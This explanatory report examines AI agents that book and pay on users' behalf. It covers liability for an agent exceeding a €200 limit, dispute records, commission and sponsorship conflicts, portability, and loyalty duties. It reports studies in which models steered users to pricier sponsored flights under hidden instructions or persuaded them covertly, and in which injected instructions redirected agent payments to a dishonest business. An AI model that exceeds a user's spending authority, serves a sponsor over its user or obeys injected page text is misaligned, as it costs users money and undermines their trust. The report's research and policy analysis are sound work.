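British regulators have raised the question of who answers for an agent's mistakes but have not settled it. Payment Expert (2026) reported in March that the Financial Conduct Authority had for the first time named agentic payments as a live policy question in a formal priorities document. British law requires explicit consent to initiate a payment, and the existing provisions for standing payment authorities cover only part of what an agent does. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks the central difficulty is deciding when an agent has exceeded the payer's authority, whether by hallucinating or by pursuing its goal too far. In July the UK government asked whether its rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised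 payments need updating. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, a separate government plan lists uncertainty about these issues as a material barrier to adopting AI in finance.

Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November, and the Consumer Bankers Association, an American lobby group, has published a white paper on possible gaps in the law. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, says that European authorities may eventually issue specific guidance, but that providers must for now fit delegation into the existing rules.

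### Terms that leave the loss with the user

The traveller could instead claim against the provider, whose agent ignored a clear limit. Consumer software companies commonly supply their products "as is" and cap the damages they will pay. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for customers outside Europe set the cap at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. A customer paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240, and one on a free plan at most $100. These terms don't affect the hotel, which can still demand its €900 from the traveller.

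Consumer law limits such terms. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid digital content to be fit for purpose and services to be performed with reasonable care and skill, and companies can't contract out of these duties. The British competition authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to transactions by AI agents, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Users of free agents may have less protection in Britain, but EU rules on digital services can also apply when people provide personal data instead of paying.

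People can disagree about how much an agent must get right to be fit for purpose. A provider can plausibly argue that no agent always picks the best hotel. A €900 payment when the limit was €200 is harder to excuse, because a simple program could have compared the two numbers.

Other consumer protections offer little help with this booking. People in the EU can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, but not hotel stays on fixed dates. New EU product-liability rules apply from 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial loss. Chargeflow notes that the EU's AI Act doesn't class shopping agents as high-risk, though the Act's disclosure duties already apply.

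Some companies may accept the risk voluntarily to win customers. The Payments Association reports that in April 2026 American Express became the first card scheme to launch protection for purchases made by agents.

### Proving what happened

The €900 might be the price of five nights at €180. The agent may have mistaken the nightly price for the total, or the traveller may have said "up to €200" without saying whether that was per night. Who is responsible depends on which of these happened, so the parties need records of the whole transaction.

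| Record | What it should contain | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed grant | The user, the agent, its provider, the limits and the expiry time | That the limit was €200 for the whole stay |
| Approval | The exact purchase on the screen, and the user's response | Whether the traveller accepted €900 |
| Action log | The pages the agent read, the tools it called and the times | That the agent took €180 for the total |
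| Receipts | The user, agent, provider, hotel and payment company, with the amount | Who accepted the booking and who took the money |

Each record should carry the same transaction number or hash, as AP2's mandates and receipts do. Blackburn and colleagues note that an agent can produce a valid signature after its user's authority has changed, or on details that differ from those the user approved. A human can make the same mistake by approving a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file the company later sends to the bank. Their design keeps a permanent record of who granted what authority, but checks at the time of payment whether the grant is still valid. After the transaction, the system seals the record and puts any refund or dispute in a linked record, so that nobody can rewrite the original. Their paper describes ChainIT's own product and doesn't show that the product would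 improve the outcome of disputes.

Hotels need evidence too. Sheridan and colleagues advise retailers to keep price histories, transaction records and old versions of their pages, so they can distinguish what the site displayed from what an agent told its user. A saved page showing €180 as the nightly rate would largely clear the hotel, but one showing €180 as the total would mean the hotel caused the mistake.

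The IETF held a session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT) at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether a problem has enough support to justify a new working group, so it may not lead to a standard. Flanagan, writing after the meeting, gives three examples of disputes that such tracing might help resolve: an agent goes over budget on a trip, buys something the user had specifically ruled out, or reveals confidential information during a legitimate task.

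These records carry the same privacy risks that she sees in identifying agents. If the hotel has to check the spending limit, it needs to know the limit, but not that the traveller is short of money. The parties could reduce the exposure by each keeping their own part of the record and disclosing it only in a dispute.

### What a log can't settle

A perfect log would include the words "up to €200" but not what the traveller meant by them. It might include the agent's explanation for choosing the room, but models can explain their choices inaccurately. It could show that a page contained a hidden instruction without proving that the instruction caused the booking. Rerunning the agent without that instruction would help test the cause, though a model can behave differently each time.

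The provider usually keeps the agent's log and may also be the defendant. A signature can show that nobody changed an entry later, but not that the provider recorded everything. UNCITRAL's guide mentions operation logs as useful information for the parties, but notes that the parties may be unable to get them when an outside company runs the system and the law protects that company's secrets. The Model Law doesn't require disclosure.

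Even with all the facts, somebody still has to decide who should pay. Ramil and colleagues propose signed delegation partly to stop owners from denying responsibility for their agents. Here it would identify the traveller, but the hotel already knows who the traveller is. The dispute is about whether a person who set a €200 limit should pay for a company's faulty software.

### What each liability rule would encourage

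Suppose one in 1,000 bookings made by an agent exceeds the user's price limit by €700. The average loss is 70 cents per booking, and comparing the price with the limit costs far less than that. Only the provider can build this check into the agent. If the provider has to cover the loss, it will add the check to save money. If users cover the loss, the provider gains from adding the check only if users would otherwise notice the problem and switch to a competitor, which is unlikely when so few of them experience it.

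| Who bears the loss | What this encourages | Likely drawback |
|---|---|---|
| User | Setting low limits and checking bookings | Users can't inspect or repair the agent |
| Agent provider | Enforcing limits in code and asking about unclear instructions | Higher fees, fewer tasks and false claims by users |
| Hotel | Checking the user's limit before accepting | Hotels may refuse agents altogether |
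| Bank or card issuer | Offering limits and watching for unusual payments | More declined payments, and costs passed on to all customers |

Making the hotel pay works only if it can see the limit. The rule also needs careful wording, because if receiving a limit makes the hotel responsible for checking it, the hotel may stop accepting limits. A rule based on what the hotel should have known, like Article 8, gives the hotel less reason to avoid learning the limit.

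The bank is well placed to protect fraud victims because it can refund them quickly and spread the cost. But it can't fix the agent, so it should be able to recover the money from someone who can. Under the new EU rules, online platforms would similarly have to compensate payment companies for refunded fraud if the platforms knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. With the same approach for agents, the bank could refund a traveller who lost money to a known attack on their agent, then claim the money from a provider that hadn't fixed the weakness.

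Ramil and colleagues propose that an agent's owner put up collateral in advance, because a single bad decision on a blockchain can empty a fund long before anyone could arbitrate. This suits agents whose owners are anonymous or hard to sue. For an ordinary hotel booking, it would tie up the traveller's money to protect businesses that already have the traveller's card details.

Businesses can divide the risk by contract instead of waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this at the European Law Institute, in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The institute had not approved them as of version 7 (28 May 2026), but it adopted separate model rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025. BriefGlance's *Financial AI's New Rules* (2026) reports that an American industry coalition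 published its own approach to liability in May, to establish who is accountable before regulators intervene. Consumers can rarely negotiate such terms, so terms written by providers and banks could leave users with most of the loss.

When an agent breaks a numerical limit, the provider seems the best party to pay, because it can prevent the mistake most easily. Having to pay would give it a reason to clarify the limit before the agent acts, for example by asking the traveller to confirm "€200 in total for five nights". A traveller who had meant €200 a night could correct the figure then. If they confirmed the wrong figure, it would be fair for them to pay.

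## Dependence on the company that runs the agent

An agent can obey a spending limit and still serve its provider better than its user. If a traveller allows €200 for a hotel, dozens of rooms may qualify, and the agent could choose the one that pays its provider the most commission. The provider can also see everything the traveller delegates and make leaving difficult, and it may stop the service, by choice or because a government orders it to.

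### How agents choose between sellers

Agents have odd preferences even when nobody pays for their choices. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products on a page. They asked three models to pick one for a typical person, using 500 versions of the page for each kind of product. Each version shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and tags, which let the researchers estimate the effect of each change separately. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, the estimates were:

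| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The shop awards the "Overall Pick" tag, and it is worth a lot of money. In the fitted model for Claude Sonnet 4, the tag adds 1.060 to a product's appeal, and a higher price subtracts 1.623 times the natural logarithm of the price. The tag therefore cancels out a price increase by a factor m if

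1.623 × ln m = 1.060, so m = e^(1.060/1.623) ≈ 1.92.

A seller with the tag could charge 92% more without becoming less attractive to this agent.

A product's position on the page also affected the agents' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much, and neither did replacing the web page with a plain list of data. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a user who changed nothing could start getting different products.

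*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation mostly by Microsoft researchers, gave the businesses agents as well. Up to 100 customers' agents searched among 300 restaurants or building contractors, asked questions, received offers and paid. A customer gained the value of the order minus its price, but the value counted only if the order met every requirement. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, some came close to the best possible total gain. But the agents accepted the first offer they received 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. So a hotel could win such a customer by answering quickly, even with a worse room.

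Customers' total gain also fell when the number of search results rose from three to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. These findings suggest that a provider could steer purchases without changing the model, by deciding which businesses its agent contacts first.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) later measured how much more a seller could charge by adding a marketing claim. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. Six of the claims looked equally strong at equal prices, each winning at least 95% of choices, but the price increases they could offset ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a hotel could add one sentence and charge €32 more for a €150 room, and the models would still choose it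 half the time.

Nearly all the models in these studies are old, so users can learn little about today's agents from their exact preferences. Agents may also be fairer than what they replace. In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), models choosing between sellers on Amazon gave most weight to ratings and price, whereas Amazon's algorithm for picking the default seller heavily favoured products that Amazon sells or ships.

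### How providers earn from the choice

An agent's preferences matter more once its provider earns money from the agent's choices. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that within six weeks the ads were bringing in money at a rate of about $100 million a year. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click an ad talk to an agent that a business pays for. A traveller could then be dealing with two agents in one app, only one of which is supposed to act in the traveller's interest.

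Commission gives the provider a more direct interest in the purchase. Liu (2026) points out in *TourMart* that hotels and airlines pay booking sites different rates. If one hotel pays 10% and another pays 15%, the site earns €18 on a €180 room at the first and €27 on a room at the same price at the second. Meta likewise hopes to earn fees on what Muse buys.

Partnerships can affect which sellers an agent considers at all. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* that ChatGPT's shopping feature is taking more of its picks from sources connected to it by a product feed. The reason may be innocent, since a feed can supply fresher prices than a web page. But a small hotel without a feed could disappear from the results.

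Companies that depend on search advertising have a particular reason to look for new income. Webster (2026), in *Google's Next Big Bet Is a Business It's Never Won*, argues that AI is reducing what Google earns per search and that Google's plan to fix this depends on a new business model. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) notes, however, that a general-purpose assistant may have no reason to favour one merchant's revenue over another's. This is true if subscriptions fund the agent, but not if merchants pay the company that runs it different rates.

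### What agents do when someone sponsors the choice

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. Hidden instructions encouraged the models to favour certain airlines but didn't require it. Each model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, and 18 of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

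Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 45% of the time, compared with about 71% in the original study. The rates depend on how researchers score the replies. When a different AI judge scored the same replies, the open models' average was 71%.

Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence. When the user asked for a neutral table of all the flights and then the cheapest acceptable one, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for OpenAI's. But this request makes price the deciding factor, so it may work less well for a traveller who would pay extra to avoid a long layover. The user also has to know that the model may favour sponsored flights.

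*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) observes that an accurate and balanced answer can still steer people towards whatever the provider profits from. Perplexity's "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions" was one of the few products to try this openly, and the company has reportedly phased it out.

People rarely notice being steered. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

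| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of the search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| By a chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference. Without them, only 22.3% of the people who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias. The harm was probably small, because most people who had preferred their book to a $1 bonus still did after learning about the sponsorship. It would be greater for a flight at twice the price.

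These results mean that users get less protection from approving each purchase. The agent that picked the hotel usually also writes the explanation the traveller reads before approving. AP2 excludes language models from its approval screen, but the screen shows only the chosen purchase, not the cheaper rooms the agent left out.

The size of the effect in commercial products is unknown. Liu compared sales messages from an AI travel agent that knew about commissions with plain descriptions of the same trips. The sales messages raised simulated travellers' acceptance rate by 7.7 percentage points. The agent and the travellers both ran on small open models, and Liu tested only borderline decisions, where a slight push could change the answer.

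Even an agent that always picks the best product for its user could raise prices. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products of different quality, where a platform earns commission on only two. In the model, people who compare products themselves can undervalue differences in quality, which keeps prices down. An agent values quality fully, so sellers of better products can sometimes charge more. In the cases that Guo and colleagues could solve, the platform earned at least as much from an agent that chooses as from an assistant that offers a shortlist. The model uses no market data, but it suggests that honest agents could leave some users worse off.

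### What the provider sees

The provider sees every errand, the €200 limit, and anything the agent read in the traveller's inbox. The limit alone is valuable to a provider that earns commission. At 10%, it makes €12 from a €120 room and €20 from a €200 one, so it has little reason to find the cheaper room for someone it knows will pay €200.

A provider's knowledge of a user can also affect how far its agent steers them. On average, the models Wu and colleagues tested recommended the expensive sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and to 48.6% of those who seemed poorer. In Maier and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 points. A rich traveller can more easily afford the higher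 fare but gets nothing extra for it.

Users can't fully control how long the provider keeps this information. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, as evidence in copyright cases brought by newspapers and authors. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. An agent's records would reveal more than most chats, because they include what the user did as well as what they asked.

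### What has to move when a user leaves

Suppose the traveller has used one agent for a year and wants to switch to another. Some of what the first agent has accumulated is easy to copy, but some of it can't be transferred.

| What the new agent needs | How it could get it |
|---|---|
| Memory, such as the names of the traveller's children | The user copies text from one provider to the other |
| Stated preferences, such as "no flights before 8 a.m." | The same way, if the old agent wrote them down |
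| Habits the old agent inferred from past choices | Often it can't, and has to learn them again |
| Passwords | Through a password manager that both agents can use |
| Access tokens | The user signs in to each service again |
| Standing permissions, such as a monthly budget | The user grants new ones and revokes the old |
| Unfinished errands, such as a compensation claim | The user explains each one and passes on the documents |

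Switching to another company's agent is slow partly because of good security. A service issues each token to a particular agent, and an AP2 mandate contains the key of the agent that may use it. If the old agent could transfer these to a new one, a thief could take them the same way. If a user has 25 connected services, and reconnecting each one takes three minutes and revoking the old permission takes another minute, the switch would take 100 minutes. Not revoking the old permissions would save time but leave the old agent with access to every account.

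Providers already let users take some of this with them. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations, and Google's Takeout service exports activity from Gemini. Anthropic added memory import and export to Claude in October 2025. To bring memories from another assistant, the user asks that assistant to list its stored memories and pastes the answer into Claude. The old provider's model writes this list and may leave things out. None of these exports moves a working permission to a new agent.

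### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and restored them on 1 July. Buying access through another company did not help, because, as The Jakarta Post (2026) reported, Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to cut off all users in all regions.

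Customers had little chance to prepare. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors four days after the shutdown. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. If agent providers added such controls, a foreign traveller in New York could lose access to an agent that Americans there could still use.

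This episode provides little evidence about the harm to ordinary users with long-established agents. Fable 5 had been on public sale for only three days, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026), so few people can have come to rely on it. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so an agent that could switch to one of them could keep working. But switching to an older model may bring back weaknesses that the newer one had fixed, such as greater susceptibility to prompt injection.

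A shutdown does more damage in the middle of a task. If the agent has changed a traveller's flight but not the hotel, the traveller may not find out until check-in. A subscription that the agent was due to cancel will renew. The tokens it held may remain valid though nobody is using them. A provider could limit the damage by sending each user a list of unfinished tasks and active permissions, if it had time.

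An agent that can use models from several companies can keep working if it loses one model, but it still depends on the company that runs it. In February 2025 the start-up Humane gave owners of its AI Pin, a wearable assistant, ten days' notice before it switched off the servers and deleted their data.

### A duty of loyalty

The law could require a provider to put its users' interests ahead of its own, as it already requires of lawyers and trustees. In European financial markets, investment firms have a weaker duty to take sufficient steps to get the best possible result when they carry out a client's order. Under a similar rule for agents, the provider couldn't book the €180 room just because it pays more commission than an equally good one at €150.

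A provider couldn't meet this duty just by telling its agent to be loyal. Maier and colleagues told GPT-4o to consider only the customer's interests but left the sponsorship information in its instructions, and the model still recommended the sponsored flight 26% of the time. Keeping information about commissions away from the agent would be safer, but the provider would also have to keep it away from whatever ranks the search results the agent reads.

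In 2019, the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more basic objection to a similar proposal for social media companies. They doubted that a company could put its users first when its directors answer to shareholders and its income comes from advertising. Lawmakers could ban commissions, but somebody would then have to pay for the agent. Britain banned commissions on retail investment advice at the end of 2012, and some advisers stopped serving people with small savings. A ban for agents could leave poorer users with a worse agent or none.

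Courts and regulators would also need a way to recognise disloyalty. A more expensive hotel may have better reviews, so one booking can't show why the agent chose it. Liu's method of comparing the same case with and without a commission could reveal a pattern over many bookings. Loyal Agents, a project of Stanford University and the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports, is working on what loyalty should mean for consumers' agents and how to build and test for it. Unlike a washing machine, an agent can change overnight after passing a test, so testers would have to repeat their work after every update. They would also need access to the commercial version, since a provider could behave better when it knows someone is testing.

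### Agents that users control

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue that agents run by the dominant internet companies would deepen surveillance and lock-in. They want "agent advocates" that users control. To make these possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that the platforms don't own, for open standards, and for regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

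This would remove the conflict of interest, but somebody would still have to run the agent. A charity or public body would see the same errands as Meta, and it could run out of money. If it depended on public funds, a government could also put pressure on it.

Running the agent on the user's own device avoids this dependence. Nobody else needs to see the user's tasks, and a model already stored on a laptop keeps working if its developer withdraws it. But the whole system has to be local. A browser on the user's computer, such as Perplexity's Comet, may still rely on the company's servers.

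The main objections to running an agent locally are about quality and security. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it can run on a good laptop but not on most phones. Agents using a model of this size can already complete some errands on live websites. But small models are often easier to manipulate. In the tests by Bansal and colleagues, injected instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest business when the agent used a small open model, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every tactic. Someone with a local agent also has to install updates, keep backups and leave the laptop on overnight. And services that admit only well-known providers may turn the agent away.

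### Portability and competition rules

European data protection law gives people a right to move their data, but that right covers only part of an agent's memory. Regulators' guidance applies it to data that people provide and data that a company observes, such as a booking history, but not to conclusions the company draws from that data. If the agent has inferred that the traveller will pay €40 to avoid a layover, the provider doesn't have to transfer that figure to a competitor. The traveller can ask for a copy under a separate right, though not necessarily in a format that another agent can read.

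Broader rights would create new risks. A file containing a year of someone's errands would be valuable to a thief, who might obtain it by hijacking the agent and requesting an export. An imported memory could also carry a hidden instruction from the old agent to the new one. Providers would therefore have to verify who is requesting a transfer and treat the imported text as untrusted, which would slow transfers.

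Competition law can stop a dominant company from blocking the channels through which users reach rival agents. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that would have excluded rival AI chatbots from WhatsApp, where Meta offers its own. The EU's Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, but its duties apply only after the European Commission has designated a company for that service. The Act's ban on companies favouring their own products is a better fit for an agent that steers users to its provider's shop than for one that steers them to whichever hotel pays the most.

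More competition might not stop providers from steering users. Users leave a bad agent only if they notice that it's bad, and most people in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues didn't. Competing providers that all earn their money from commissions would also have the same reason to steer. Portability is more likely to help if users can learn from independent tests which agent to move to.

### The case for a large provider

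Large providers can spend far more on security than a household or a small charity, which could not easily build safeguards like those Meta built for Muse or Anthropic built against prompt injection. A provider with millions of users can also see an attack on one of them and protect the rest. For someone who would otherwise run an unmaintained agent on an old laptop, thieves are probably a greater danger than commissions.

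Merchants also have more reason to approve an agent that brings many customers, although this didn't stop Amazon from blocking Muse. A large provider might negotiate discounts that no traveller could get alone. But if a hotel offers the provider €10 per booking to attract its users, the provider can pass the money on as a discount or keep it as commission, and the users may never find out which.

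Redress is currently the weakest part of the case. A large company can afford to refund a €900 mistake and has a reputation to protect, while someone who runs their own agent has nobody to claim a refund from. But standard terms often cap what large providers pay, so this advantage helps users only if the provider promises refunds or the law requires them.

Rules on disclosure and portability could leave most of the security benefits intact, because those benefits don't require a provider to earn commission or to keep memories in a form that other agents can't use. A ban on commissions would make it harder to offer agents for free, so lawmakers might first require providers to show, before the user approves a purchase, what they earn from it and the cheapest option that met the request. The evidence on "Sponsored" labels suggests that disclosing the commission would do little by itself. Showing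 the cheapest option seems more promising, because the user can see how much more the agent's choice costs.
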